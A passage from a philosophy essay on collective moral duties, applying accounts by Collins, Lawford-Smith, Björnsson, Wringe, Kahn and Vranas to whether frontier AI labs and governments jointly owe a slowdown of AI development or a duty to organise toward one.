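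Collins could reply that a decision may be tacit or unconscious. But then, Björnsson argues, unorganised groups can make decisions too. He imagines a beach where one stranger wades out towards a struggling swimmer. Others follow, each adjusting to the people next to them, until they form a human chain and bring the swimmer in, though nobody has committed to any procedure. If Fara's behaviour involved a decision in some minimal sense, it is hard to deny that the chain's did too.

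He also questions whether a group must already have a procedure for deciding before it can have a duty. Strangers on a beach can acquire one very easily, since one of them only has to make a suggestion and the others agree. Organised groups are not always quicker or more reliable. Some parliamentary procedures take years, and some countries' rules for forming governments often fail to produce one. These comparisons seriously weaken the objection, because it seems strange that a group with a procedure can have a duty while a group that could adopt one in a minute cannot.

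On Björnsson's own account, a group is obliged to do something if it is morally important that the group does it, and if its members would ensure that it happens, in a normal way, by caring as much as morality can demand of them. Caring about something here means being disposed to notice what affects it and to put effort and resources into making it go better.

The words "in a normal way" exclude flukes. Lawford-Smith describes a cattle farm that will close if fewer than 60% of its regular customers order in a particular month. By chance, many of them fall ill or travel that month, and the farm closes. The customers caused it to close, but such luck cannot show that they had a duty to close it.

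The group does not need a mind of its own, because its duty derives from moral demands on its members, who are agents and can respond to those demands. This is a good answer to the objection, though critics may wonder whether something so derivative counts as a duty. Björnsson sees some promise in a related argument against his view. It holds that an agent with a duty should be able to respond to the reasons for it, and that perhaps only the people in the human chain, not the chain itself, respond to the swimmer's need.

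Two of Björnsson's examples count against replacing group duties with coordination duties. In one, a ferry would capsize if many of its passengers moved sideways in step, but they are all tired after work and sitting quietly. Together they plausibly have a duty not to capsize the ferry, but no one has to coordinate with anyone or even signal willingness to. In the other, you and two companions could save a swimmer if all three of you helped, but unknown to you, the other two would refuse whatever you did. As with the callous strangers at the beam, Björnsson thinks the group still has its duty, although you have no real reason to signal willingness.

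The ferry is a useful comparison for the duty not to endanger people. Labs could have a joint duty not to create a catastrophe even while none was close to creating one. The labs are less innocent than the passengers, though, because they know they are already moving.

Two lake examples show how much difference such knowledge makes. In Lawford-Smith's, a hundred people drop litter into a small lake on a hundred successive days, each with good reason to think that nobody else is doing it, and eventually the fish die. She concludes that each person was responsible for littering, but that there was no further entity with a duty to protect the fish. In Björnsson's, from *Essentially Shared Obligations*, three boat owners have just learned that the solvent they use is killing the fish in their lake. Each thinks she might make a difference by taking a little trouble to dispose of it safely. It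 is much more natural to say that the boat owners ought to save the fish. Lawford-Smith's example depends largely on the litterers' ignorance of one another, whereas the labs know about one another.

### Duties that pass through the members

Bill Wringe also accepts that unorganised groups can have duties, but he answers the objection differently. As Lawford-Smith reports, Wringe denies that whoever has an obligation must also be responsible for fulfilling it. In his view, the global community has an obligation to secure the means of subsistence for the poor, and its members must act on it, in part by coordinating with each other. Because the duty is addressed to the members, it can guide deliberation even though the group cannot deliberate. Wringe limits this to groups that could become agents.

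The law similarly separates who owes a debt from who has to pay it. When someone dies owing money, the estate, which cannot think, owes the debt, and the executor has to pay it. The comparison gives Wringe only limited support, because the debt began with a person who could make decisions, and the law created estates for this purpose.

Lawford-Smith says that she and Wringe agree that individuals should take steps to organise, but disagree about why. Wringe derives each person's duty from the duty of the wider group, while Lawford-Smith derives it from the good that an organised group could do. If they do agree on this, the labs should take the same steps on either account. But if everyone failed to take them, only Wringe could say that the labs and states had together broken a duty to the people they harmed.

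Other philosophers still hold that a duty must guide its holder's deliberation, but argue that people can deliberate as members of a "we". Blomberg and Petersson (2020) describe two rescuers, Alessandro and Olivier, who can save two children only by working together. It would make sense to tell them, "You must save the two children!" Each can take that as an answer to what the two of them ought to do, and then work out their own part.

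This kind of reasoning can settle questions that ordinary individual reasoning cannot. In *Group Duties* Collins discusses two beachgoers who see a swimmer drowning and cannot communicate. They can both start a rescue, or they can work together on an emergency call, for which one has a phone and the other knows the number. Suppose the swimmer has a 90% chance of surviving if both attempt the rescue, 60% if both work on the call, and no chance if they do different things. Let p be the probability that the other person will attempt the rescue. An individual does better by attempting it if

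0.9p > 0.6(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 0.4. But p depends on what the other person expects, and they are stuck with the same problem. Someone who asks "What should we do?" simply compares 90%, 60% and zero, sees that the rescue is best, and starts it.

Collins thinks an openly shared goal is enough to lead individuals to the same answer. The goal gives each beachgoer a little evidence that the other will choose the better plan, and the evidence grows as each realises the other has it too. But both plans serve the goal of saving the swimmer, so the goal gives neither person a reason to expect one plan rather than the other unless they are already thinking about what is best for the pair.

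Anne Schwenkenbecher, who also defends joint duties, puts even more weight on what people know. In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, she criticises Collins's scheme as a "three-sizes-fit-all" approach that does not always deliver the promised clarity. She would look first at what the people involved know, and only then at what kind of group they are. On this approach, people can have a joint duty when each has good reason to see a problem as one for them to solve together. They don't need a group mind, because each of them can deliberate.

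Schmid requires a more specific kind of knowledge, that the failure is "ours". In his version of the subway example, passengers are outraged to see people on an unlit train beside theirs ignoring an assault. The other train's window is acting as a mirror, so the passengers know that somebody is behaving terribly but not that they are the ones doing it. Schmid thinks strangers can be to blame together when they know, or should know, that the failure is "ours". Because he already counts such strangers as an agent, he rejects the premise that a group without a procedure for deciding cannot be one.

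Petersson also defends a weak kind of group agency, which exists when members act as they do because they see the group as a single unit of activity. He uses it to limit blame. If two people could have lifted a girder off someone, every pair of people in the world failed to lift it, but blame falls only on those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to.

All these appeals to "we" are harder to apply to the AI race. The beachgoers gain nothing by letting each other down, while a lab may gain a great deal by carrying on as others slow. It is also unclear who "we" are. The head of an American lab might conclude that we should slow down if "we" means all the labs, but that we must stay ahead of China if "we" means the democracies. Thinking as a group can therefore strengthen a race between groups. A duty to think as "we" does not help much until it is clear who belongs, and in a shared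 danger the natural answer is everyone whose action could prevent it.

### Where the labs and states stand

Before the summer of 2026, the labs were only a combination with respect to slowing down. Each wanted to lead, so their goals differed. The employees from different companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July openly shared a goal. If they were also ready to respond to one another's actions, they were a coalition, but one made up of individuals. Their signatures did not make their employers members.

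The declarations of 12 September came closer to creating a coalition of labs. The lab heads spoke in public, so each could see what the others had endorsed, which meets the requirement of openness. It is unclear whether they endorsed the same goal. They shared a goal if each simply wanted the frontier to advance more slowly, but not if each wanted it to advance more slowly while their own lab was ahead. Critics such as Sacks and Karpf suspected something like the latter. The agents in question are also the companies, and a chief executive's post is weaker evidence of what a company endorses than a decision by the company itself.

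Members of a coalition must also be disposed to respond to each other. Anthropic's one firm commitment, to give outside evaluators lasting access, may have been a good step, but it is poor evidence of responsiveness because it did not depend on what the others did. The leading American labs are best described as having become a borderline coalition in September, since they stated a shared aim but have so far shown little sign that they would act on it together.

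They are not yet an organised group, even by a generous standard such as Lawford-Smith's. Under that standard, someone has to establish common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two agents have to let these influence their decisions, and someone has to assign the roles. One agent can do the first and last of these for everybody. Amodei's essay supplied goals and a list of steps, but on 12 September nobody set up a procedure for assigning roles or received a role.

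The labs could meet that standard quickly. If companies that fix prices can be a collective, so can companies that agree on a limit to the pace of training and on a committee to interpret it. Once they had agreed, even Collins would accept that the group could have a duty to slow AI. But if labs have no joint duty until they organise, a lab that wants to avoid the duty has a reason not to join. To stop labs from escaping the duty this way, Collins and Lawford-Smith rely on a separate duty to organise.

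States are harder to classify. The United States and China are each highly organised, but on slowing AI they form a combination with each other and with the labs. Members of a coalition must share a goal, at least tacitly, and be ready to respond to one another in pursuing it. Collins says that everyone in a café tacitly shares the goal that no bomb goes off there, even if nobody is thinking about it. Labs and states presumably share the goal that no AI system kills everyone, so they might meet the first condition for being a coalition to avoid catastrophe, even if they are not one for slowing down. But rival governments that expect to be cheated are not ready to respond to one another in pursuing that goal.

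Björnsson's condition gives a clearer result for the labs than for the states. If the leading American labs all cared about the danger as much as morality can demand, they could probably use their lead to slow the frontier for some months. That is enough for a joint duty, limited to what they could ensure. If both governments cared that much, they might still misjudge the risk or each other's intentions, and caring would not by itself give them a way to check. It is uncertain whether caring would ensure a slowdown, and so whether they have a joint duty to bring one about. There is a stronger case that they have a duty to find out whether they can.

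The declarations mattered most on the accounts that tie duty to knowledge. A lab head who has publicly called for a slower pace can no longer say he saw the race as other people's doing. Until then, the labs were at some risk of resembling Schmid's passengers, because they deplored a race they were running themselves. For Wringe and Björnsson, the declarations are better evidence of a duty that probably existed already.

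None of these accounts determines how much each lab must do. Schulz points out that deriving individual duties from a collective one requires a way to divide it, which raises further moral questions. For example, equal cuts in the pace of work would preserve the leader's advantage, while larger cuts for the leader would let the others catch up and might do more to slow the frontier.

The agency objection is strongest against a duty of humanity, or of all labs and states together, because so few of the members could recognise a common task and act on it. It is weak against a handful of companies whose leaders know one another, have publicly named the same problem and could quickly set up a procedure for making decisions together. The table applies each account to the AI race, though the philosophers were writing about other cases.

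| Account | When a group can have a duty, or be to blame | Leading American labs | Labs and states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | The right action is obvious; otherwise it may be to blame for not organising | To blame for not organising | Probably the same |
| Collins | It has a shared procedure for deciding | Not yet; borderline coalition since September 2026 | No; a combination |
| Lawford-Smith | It has common goals and assigned roles | Not yet | No |
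| Wringe | It could become an agent | Yes, even before 2026 | Probably |
| Björnsson | Its members would ensure the result by caring enough | Probably, for a slowdown of months | Uncertain |
| Schwenkenbecher | Its members have reason to see the problem as theirs together | Yes, more clearly since September 2026 | Doubtful |
| Schmid | Its members know, or should know, that the failure is "ours" | Yes, more clearly since September 2026 | Doubtful |

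## The duty of each actor to help build a group that can act

Each lab and state may already have a duty to organise, even if, as Stephanie Collins argues, they cannot yet owe a slowdown as a group. Her paper *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* sets out when an agent has this duty and what it requires.

### When the duty arises and what it requires

When no single agent can do a task, Collins looks for a different task that one agent can do. A passer-by who cannot lift a beam alone can still call to the people across the street, and so can have a duty to call.

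Between them, the 2013 paper and the 2019 book *Group Duties* give roughly five conditions for a duty of this kind:

1. Something morally important needs doing.
2. No existing agent can do it.
3. The agents concerned could do it together, and would do it if each took suitable steps.
4. No other group is better placed to do it.
5. Each agent can take these steps at a reasonable cost.

The United States could perhaps slow frontier AI by itself for some months. If so, it could have a direct duty to do that. The duty to organise would apply to a longer slowdown, which would still need other countries.

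Collins's main example is a person drowning off a beach. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, describes a similar case in more detail. On a calm day, someone is struggling in the water beside a capsized dinghy, about 300 metres out. A lifeboat is ready to launch, but it needs a crew of at least three, and nobody can alert the regular crew in time. The bystanders are good swimmers, and some know how to operate the boat.

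Because no bystander can rescue the swimmer alone, each has a duty to help get a crew together, not a duty to carry out the rescue. For example, a woman who knows the boat might call out that she can steer and needs two people to pull the swimmer aboard, and two others might run over.

The steps have to be "responsive", which for Collins means acting towards someone with the aim of getting them to respond to their own reasons or duties. Remarking to nobody in particular that something should be done is not enough. The right step also changes as other people act. Before anyone has spoken, it may be best to call for volunteers. Once the woman has called for two people, it is better to join her crew than to recruit a rival one, which would get in the way.

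Once the three have agreed, they are a group with a simple way of deciding, and the group has a duty to attempt the rescue. Kahn (2018) explains in *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics* that the group then has decisive moral reason to adopt a plan that can succeed, and its members have a duty to perform their assigned roles. They must also monitor the group and press it to do its duty if it fails to.

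Collins later split the members' duty into two stages, which Schulz quotes. Members must first use their positions to get the group to assign roles that would probably be enough if people performed them, and then perform their own. In the lifeboat, someone who notices that nobody is ready to throw a rope should say so and then do their own part.

### A frontier of five labs

Suppose only five labs, A to E, are at the frontier of AI. All five want the frontier to advance more slowly, but none can slow it alone. Each can still do a lot without waiting for the others.

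| Area | What one lab can do alone | What needs others |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Publish a draft limit on training, with a way to measure it | Agreeing on one limit |
| Data | Publish its own computing use and safety test results | Comparable figures for the whole frontier |
| Inspection | Admit outside inspectors | Inspectors whom every lab admits and trusts |
| Law | Ask the authorities whether labs may agree on a limit | Permission, and partners to sign |
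| Commitment | Promise to keep to the limit if enough others do | Enough matching promises to bring it into force |

A lab cannot excuse itself from any step in the middle column by saying that no one can slow AI alone. It might object that some of these steps are too risky. Publishing a draft carries little risk, but detailed data on computing could help rivals, and inspectors could leak secrets. If risk is the problem, the lab should look for a safer version of the same step, such as giving the data to an auditor who publishes only totals.

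When commitments are conditional, one offer may not be enough. Suppose A, B and C each promise to keep to the limit if three other labs do. D promises to keep to it if all four others do, and E makes no promise. None of these promises takes effect, because D is waiting for E, and without D the first three are each one partner short. If A, B and C now lower their requirement to two partners, their promises take effect together. If E joins later, D's condition is also met, and the limit covers all five labs.

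A's original promise was reasonable when A made it, but repeating it would have achieved nothing once D and E had shown their positions. To meet its duty, a lab has to listen to the answers and revise its offer, provided the new terms would still do some good and are not too burdensome.

Even after their promises take effect, A, B and C need a way to make joint decisions, such as how to interpret the limit and what to do about a breach. One party cannot create this procedure just by deferring to the others. In a reply to critics of *Group Duties*, Collins imagines deciding by herself to do whatever a majority of her four critics wanted. The five would not become a collective, because the critics would have committed themselves to nothing. Likewise, E would not join the group just by copying its limit.

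The new group would have a duty to do only what it can. If D and E could advance the frontier just as fast by themselves, A, B and C could not slow it and would have no duty to do so. They would still have strong reason to keep trying to bring in D and E, and they would now have an existing agreement to offer them.

### Acting together without forming a group

The "coordination duties" in Collins's 2019 book are broader than the duty to organise in her 2013 paper. These duties require members of an unorganised group to respond to one another with the aim of either forming an organised group or bringing about the result directly.

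One of Collins's critics, Anne Schwenkenbecher, describes a trail ride on which a rider falls off her horse. Schwenkenbecher tends to her while another rider minds the horses, and a cyclist and some paramedics also help. Collins thinks the riders may already have had a way of deciding things together. The cyclist and the paramedics probably shared no such procedure with them and did not need one. She concludes that forming an organised group is often unnecessary, because people who openly share a moral goal can manage by responding to one another.

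Lawford-Smith also describes two ways people can act together. In the first, which she calls mutual responsiveness, people fit their actions to what they see others doing. A student who notices others painting signs for a protest might start fixing the finished signs to poles, without anyone telling her to. This works well when people share a goal and can see what needs doing. In the second, people form a group agent that assigns the roles. Lawford-Smith thinks this is somewhat more reliable, and that problems such as climate change need it because the roles are too varied for people to work out separately.

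Slowing AI seems to need both routes. If one lab admits inspectors or publishes its safety tests, others can copy it without an agreement. But no lab can tell just by watching its rivals how large a training run should be or when a limit on size should end, so someone has to decide for all of them. Labs could also prepare for mutual responsiveness, for example by making it a known norm that every lab suspends the kind of training that led to a serious accident.

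Collins also describes how people can fail to act together even though they all want the same thing. Suppose every rider cares only about helping Jane, but each believes that the others want to carry on with the ride. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Lab heads who privately wanted a slower race but assumed that their rivals did not would be in the same position. Even a public statement that took little effort would then be useful, because it would correct a false belief. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that individuals have a duty to signal their willingness to coordinate when people could do more good together than the sum of what each could do alone.

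### Organising also takes other people

An obvious objection is that organising depends on other people as much as slowing AI does. If no lab can have a duty to slow frontier AI development because the others might refuse, it is hard to see how a lab could have a duty to organise them, since they might refuse that too. Being the first link in a human chain is pointless if nobody will be the second, and signalling willingness to people who will not signal back may be just as pointless.

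Lawford-Smith raises this objection against her own view and replies that an agent can signal alone even though it cannot form a group alone. She and Collins therefore speak of a duty to take steps towards forming a group, not a duty to form one. She adds that these steps are usually far less burdensome than the joint action itself. Between strangers, a nod may be enough. Sometimes even signalling is too dangerous to require, as it would be for prisoners in a labour camp whose guards shoot anyone who tries to organise.

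This is a good reply, because the agent can take the first step without a partner. Later steps depend on how others respond, but by then the agent knows more about who is willing. In the five-lab example, A could publish its terms without B, and had to revise them only after the others answered.

As Lawford-Smith admits, the reply means that everyone could do their duty and still fail. Several people might be willing to stop an assault, yet none might be willing to stand closest to the attacker. Willing labs might likewise disagree about who should accept the tightest limit. She thinks failure is less likely when the people involved are flexible and already have rules or accepted ways of choosing leaders. Companies have an advantage over strangers here because they have lawyers, money and long experience of making contracts, but they also have far more to argue about.

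Kahn thinks actors can have a duty to organise even if their efforts might fail. She compares this duty to that of people who put on a firework display to take precautions. They must reduce the risk of injury, but they cannot guarantee that nobody will be hurt, and it would be unfair to blame them for an accident that happened despite reasonable precautions. On this view, a lab that made serious and repeated offers to organise would not be to blame if its rivals refused.

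### What the separate duties leave out

Björnsson objects that a list of individual duties does not capture what the group owes. In one of his examples, you could save a swimmer only with the help of two companions, who would refuse. He thinks the group still has a duty to save the swimmer, but you have no duty even to signal to the others. He supports this by considering what you would regret. It would be odd to regret having kept quiet if you later learned that the others would never have helped, but regret would make sense if you learned that a word from you would have persuaded them.

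Collins replies that she requires people to signal only when the burden is reasonable. If the others are certain to refuse, any burden may be unreasonable. But if signalling is no burden at all, she thinks people should still do it, because the others will then know that the failure is theirs alone.

That benefit seems small while a swimmer is drowning, but it is larger in the AI race, where employees, customers and governments are watching. When rivals refuse a public offer, these observers learn which labs are blocking an agreement, and some may be able to pressure those labs. So a lab may have good reason to make an offer even if it is sure its rivals will refuse.

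Collins also answers Björnsson's example of the tired ferry passengers, arguing that each passenger does have a coordination duty and performs it by sitting still, without having to think about it. This handles the example, but only by stretching the word "coordination" to cover people who take no notice of one another.

The remaining disagreement is about what people mean when they say that a group ought to act. Björnsson argues that if such a statement is true whenever the members have coordination duties, then the group has a duty in the sense the speaker intended. Collins answers that she aims to replace what the speaker meant with something defensible. In her view, the value of the result and the group's joint ability are enough to explain why each member must do something, without appealing to a group duty.

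As with the dispute between Wringe and Lawford-Smith, the answer affects how to judge a failure more than what a lab should do next.

### Offers that cost nothing

A duty to take steps could be too easy to meet. A lab might give speeches about cooperation, attend meetings and sign open letters while continuing to train models as fast as it can. Lawford-Smith treats the ease of signalling willingness as an advantage, which it is among strangers on a beach, because nobody there gains by pretending to be willing. But a lab gains if its rivals slow down while it carries on, so they have reason to doubt any signal it can send without giving anything up.

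But the duty is stricter than this objection supposes. Collins requires steps that aim at "a collective that can reliably address the circumstance", and a lab that expects its speeches to achieve nothing is not aiming at that. Kahn would judge agents by whether they took sensible and sufficient steps, and thinks how much they should sacrifice depends partly on how serious the harm is. When the harm could be catastrophic, a lab should accept considerable sacrifices.

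A useful test is whether a step gives another lab something it can accept, copy or check, such as a draft agreement with a numerical limit, a starting date and a minimum number of signatories. Merely saying that the race is going too fast fails this test, although it may clear up a misunderstanding about what the lab wants. The duty becomes more demanding as others respond. If lab B accepts lab A's terms and A then keeps finding reasons to delay, A has broken its duty, however good its first offer was.

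It is less clear whether a lab can meet its duty by organising while it continues to race. In *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics*, Kahn argues that when many people's ordinary actions sustain a social injustice, those people usually have a duty to organise rather than to stop contributing. Stopping would mean withdrawing from much of social life, and one person's withdrawal would hardly help the victims. Neither reason applies well to a frontier lab. Nobody needs to train the next frontier model to live a decent life, and because there are so few frontier labs, one lab's restraint could make a noticeable difference.

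In later work, *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) argues that when serious harm is close and organising would take too long, people should also avoid the kind of action that causes the harm, if their restraint could help prevent it. Organising is still the main long-term solution, because it can prevent the harm more reliably and share the burdens more fairly. If she is right, a lab cannot justify carrying on as before by pointing to ongoing negotiations.

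### When too few respond

The duty may also seem to disappear when people need it most. If Collins is right that an actor can't reasonably be expected to bear any burden when others are certain to refuse, then the more stubborn a lab's rivals are, the less the lab has to do.

A similar problem arises after a group has formed. Bill Wringe objects that on Collins's account, members can escape their membership duties by dropping their commitment to the group's procedure. He thinks a duty that ends when someone refuses to perform it is not much of a duty. Collins calls this a fair concern but replies that someone who leaves may still have ordinary duties to rejoin, to press the group from outside, or to work towards the same result alone. If C walked out of its agreement with A and B, for example, it would no longer have a member's duties to them, but all the reasons for joining would still apply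 to it.

It matters whether a lab knows that its rivals will refuse to join or only expects them to. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas argues that members of a group with a duty are not released just because they reasonably believe that others will not do their part. This rule is sensible for the AI race because, if pessimism about rivals were an excuse, all the labs might be excused even though all of them were willing to do their part.

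Refusals also may not be final. Someone who refuses to help a drowning swimmer has only minutes to reconsider, while a lab or government may reconsider after an accident, a change of leadership or a better offer. One refusal may justify waiting before trying again, but it does not justify giving up for good.

A rough calculation shows how much pessimism the duty can survive. Let p be the probability that a step leads to a working group, V the value of the harm the group would prevent, and c the cost of the step. The step is worth taking if

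pV > c.

Suppose a step costs a lab $10 million and the group would prevent $1 trillion of harm. The step is worth taking if it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. These figures are invented, nobody can estimate so small a probability, and Collins does not define reasonable cost this way. Still, when the possible harm is so large, a lab needs very strong evidence that its efforts are hopeless before it can stop trying.

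### Dividing the burden

Every lab's duty to help organise leaves open how much each should do. Schulz illustrates the problem with a student society that ought to organise a protest. Its three members have to get a permit, run a social media campaign and paint a banner. There are six ways to give each member one task, and more if they split the tasks.

The duty to organise may not avoid this problem, even though each agent already holds it separately. Schulz says that duties to respond to one another mostly require people to work out who should do what, and leave the answer open. He also notes that Collins's account of members' duties seems to endorse any division of roles that would achieve the goal, whether or not it is fair.

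Sharing work among several actors does not reduce each one's blame in proportion. In Schulz's example, a blackmailer takes on a partner. Each does half the work, but neither deserves only half the blame. Likewise, if five labs neglect to organise, none can say that it bears only a fifth of the blame because it had only a fifth of the work to do.

There are four plausible ways to divide the burden of organising. The first is by contribution to the risk. Kahn argues that people who are likely to contribute to a harm have a stronger duty to organise against it than people who could only help prevent it. She looks at future contributions, so a new lab planning enormous training runs could have a strong duty to organise even if it has added little to the risk so far.

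Another possibility is to divide the burden by capacity, meaning the money, staff and expertise needed to organise. Capacity does not always match contribution, since a rich technology company may be able to pay for inspections without building frontier models itself. In *The Tripartite Model* Collins suggests that a member's share of a group's blame may depend on what the member contributed to a wrong, while its share of the group's duty may depend on its power within the group.

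Some actors can influence what others do. A government can compel the labs under its authority, and the head of a leading lab can prompt other lab heads to speak, as Amodei's essay did in September 2026. An influential actor can often achieve more with one step than others could with many, so it makes sense for influential actors to go first.

Finally, the burden could depend on an agent's lead in the race. A lab that is three months ahead can offer to wait up to three months without falling behind, while the same delay would push a lab in fourth place further back.

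The table gives a rough judgement of how the four criteria apply.

| Actor | Contribution to risk | Capacity | Influence | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading American lab | High | High | High | Some |
| A well-funded lab just behind | High | High | Medium | None |
| A developer of open-weight models, months behind | Disputed | Medium | Low, though its refusal could deter others | None |
| The US government | Indirect | Very high | Very high over American labs | Its labs lead |

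The leading American labs bear a large share of the duty under all four criteria. The US government also bears a large share under capacity, influence and national lead, even though it does not build most of the systems itself. Deciding who should start therefore does not depend much on which criterion is best.

The criteria of contribution and lead conflict when applied to labs behind the leaders. A well-funded lab in fourth place adds to the pressure on the leaders and may soon build equally dangerous systems, so it owes a lot if the burden depends on contribution. But it has no lead to give up. If the burden depended only on lead, the labs trying hardest to catch up would owe the least, and the leaders would have good reason to expect those labs to use any slowdown to overtake them.

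Being in the lead can also make a lab less persuasive. Other labs pay attention to the leader, but they may suspect that any terms it proposes are meant to preserve its position. The leader might then do more good by committing itself to a limit and letting someone else draft the common rules.

Different criteria may suit different parts of the work. The most influential actors are best placed to convene the others, and those with the most capacity can pay for inspections. A lab with a lead can more easily slow down first. The labs that add most to the danger should accept the tightest limits, even if they are not ahead.

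Disagreement over a fair division of the work is not always a reason to hold back. Schulz quotes Schwenkenbecher's example of a farewell present for a colleague. Someone may reasonably give less if others are not paying their share, but that seems much harder to justify when a person's life depends on the contribution. A lab that thinks its share of the work is unfair can object, but it should do the work in the meantime if the danger is serious and the extra burden is reasonable.

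## What "ought implies can" rules out

Agents have a duty to organise only if they could succeed together, so the duty would lapse if slowing AI were impossible. Amodei claimed in November 2026 that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Two of his three reasons, AI's benefits and the prospect of building it safely, concern only whether a pause would be good. The third, about authoritarian states, is relevant to feasibility only if he means that those states would carry on regardless. He presumably thinks Anthropic itself could stop, since he said it would if safe AI proved impossible.

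Calling a slowdown infeasible can mean at least four things: that no lab can halt AI by itself, that the labs together are not an agent and so cannot do anything, that they could slow down but will not, or that they would probably fail if they tried. People often conflate these objections, but "ought implies can" excuses only those who cannot act, and most of the objections do not show that anyone is unable to act.

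### Ability and opportunity

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, gives a precise version of the principle. If an agent has an obligation at a certain time to do something, then at that time it has both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Ability means having the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity means being in a situation where the agent can use them. A strong chess player has the ability to beat a weaker one, but lacks the opportunity if the weaker player refuses to play.

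This sense of "can" is broad. People can do something even if it would kill them, although it may be unreasonable to expect it of them. They can also do something they will probably fail at, such as beating a chess opponent who usually wins.

Vranas defends "ought implies can" in three steps. Anyone with an obligation to do something has a reason to do it. A reason for action is always a reason for something the agent could potentially do. An agent could potentially do whatever it has the ability and opportunity to do, and nothing else. He admits that critics may dispute the second step, but without it, a mother whose baby was in the path of a train could have a reason to run faster than light.

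The main doubt about "ought implies can" comes from cases where people make themselves unable to do what they owe. A man promises to marry a woman in Boston at 9 a.m., but at 8:30 he boards a plane to Seattle. At 8:57 it is natural for her to tell him that he ought to be there by nine, although he cannot be.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used cases like this in 1984 to argue that "ought" does not strictly imply "can" and only suggests it in conversation. When people say what someone ought to do, they are usually giving advice. Advising the impossible is pointless, so listeners assume the speaker thinks the action is possible. They have no reason to assume this when the speaker is assigning blame instead.

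Vranas replies that the woman could just as naturally say "you ought to be here" at 9:01, when nobody thinks the man still has an obligation to arrive by nine. She is probably blaming him. If he asked what he should do now, she would tell him to come back as soon as he could. On Vranas's view, the original obligation ended when the man could no longer fulfil it, and other obligations replaced it, including one to apologise.

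If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, a lab's inability to slow AI would not by itself release it from a duty to do so. But the case for a duty does not depend on his view, because even Vranas's strict principle excuses much less than it first seems to.

The principle applies to what agents ought to do, and Vranas (2024) argues that it fails for claims about what ought to happen. Suppose every runner in a race has promised to finish first. It then ought to be the case that they all finish at the same moment, even though they may be unable to coordinate this. "AI development ought to slow" could likewise be true even if nobody could slow it, but then nobody would have a duty to slow it.

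### What one lab can do

No lab controls its rivals, so "ought implies can" rules out a duty for any single lab to halt AI worldwide, but hardly anyone claims that a lab has such a duty. The disputed duties concern a lab's own conduct, such as whether it builds dangerous systems or tries to reach an agreement.

The chess example shows how one lab's unwillingness can leave another unable to act. Suppose labs B, C, D and E all refuse to discuss a limit on training. Lab A then has no opportunity to agree on one with them, so it has an excuse for not being party to an agreement. The four that refused do not have this excuse, because each could have talked to A.

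If all five labs refuse to talk, each can give the other four's refusal as its excuse. But like the callous strangers at the beam, they have no excuse as a group, because nobody outside the five stopped them from talking.

A lab can also have a duty that depends on what others do, such as a duty to slow down if enough rivals slow down too. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, considers someone who has an obligation to vaccinate you tomorrow if they make a vaccine today. They may be unable to make the vaccine, and therefore unable to vaccinate you, but they can still avoid breaking the obligation. Similarly, a lab breaks its duty only if it races on after enough rivals have slowed. It can always avoid doing that, so its lack of control over its rivals does not cancel the duty.

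### What several labs can do together

Another version of the objection is that the labs together can do nothing because they are not an agent, and only agents can do things. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe attributes an argument of this kind to Lawford-Smith. On her account, someone can do something only if they can try to do it and would be reasonably likely to succeed. Only an agent can try, so a group that is not an agent cannot do anything in this sense.

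Wringe replies that "can" also has a plural sense. When people say that some students can surround a building, they mean that the students can do it together, not that each student can do it alone or that they have merged into a single agent. The plural sense also applies to opponents. In May 2017 Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, the leaders of Britain's two main parties, could together make the general election close, but nobody would call them a joint agent.

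This plural sense matters for excuses too. Suppose a boat is sinking close to land, and the crew could save the passengers who cannot swim if everyone else jumped out and swam ashore. There is no time to set up a way of making group decisions. If the others drown because the swimmers stay on board, the swimmers cannot excuse themselves by saying, "We could not have saved them," because they could have, even though they never formed an agent.

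It is harder to say exactly when a group has a joint ability. Wringe sets out an account by the philosopher Felix Pinkert, in which people can do something together immediately if exactly one way of doing it stands out and each of them believes their own part is needed. They can also have the ability indirectly, if they can do something together now that would put them in that position later and the relevant people know this. A longer chain of such steps also counts.

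On this account, the labs could not have slowed AI directly in September 2026, because no single way of doing so stood out as the one everyone should follow. They could have limited computing power, delayed releases or stopped using AI to automate research. But they may have been able to slow it indirectly. If the obvious first step was to send representatives to agree on a limit, and the labs believed this would work, they could have taken that step and then kept to the limit. So even on a strict account of joint ability, the labs can jointly slow AI as long as they can see a way to do it.

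Wringe thinks the requirement about beliefs is too strict. He imagines rescuers who save a whole crew from drowning, one person at a time. At each stage they see only how to reach the next person, and they hope to save everyone. If they would also have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, it seems that they were able from the start to save the whole crew, although none of them believed they could.

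He also worries that the requirement would let people reduce a group's obligations by spreading pessimism. If a group can do something only when its members believe in a way of doing it, anyone who persuades them that it is hopeless removes both the ability and the duty. This is a serious problem in the AI race, where influential people regularly tell one another that a pause is impossible. They may be sincere, but a belief should not cancel a duty just by becoming widespread.

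On Collins's simpler definition, a group that is not an agent can bring about an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. "Robustly" excludes flukes. If fifty philosophers each throw a dart at the bull's-eye, all fifty might hit it by luck. But in most similar situations at least one would miss, so the group does not have the ability to hit it with all fifty darts.

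Her definition also makes ability depend on how precisely one describes the outcome. In early 1989, people probably had the ability to make the Berlin Wall fall, but nobody had the ability to make it fall on 9 November. Likewise, the labs may be able to slow frontier progress noticeably even if they cannot hold it to an exact rate.

Collins wants to stop people from claiming inability when they only lack the will. For example, she thinks humanity can make everyone who is able to touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. This sounds absurd only because so few people would bother. If aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless everyone did it, no one would doubt that humanity could.

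Philosophers disagree about what a joint ability is. For instance, Albertzart (2025) rejects the common view that it belongs to several agents as a plurality, and *Joint abilities* gives an account based on relations instead. But joint ability does not require a joint agent on any of these views. Collins's separate objection, that large unorganised groups have no duties, does not support the claim that the labs can do nothing together.

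### Unwillingness is not inability

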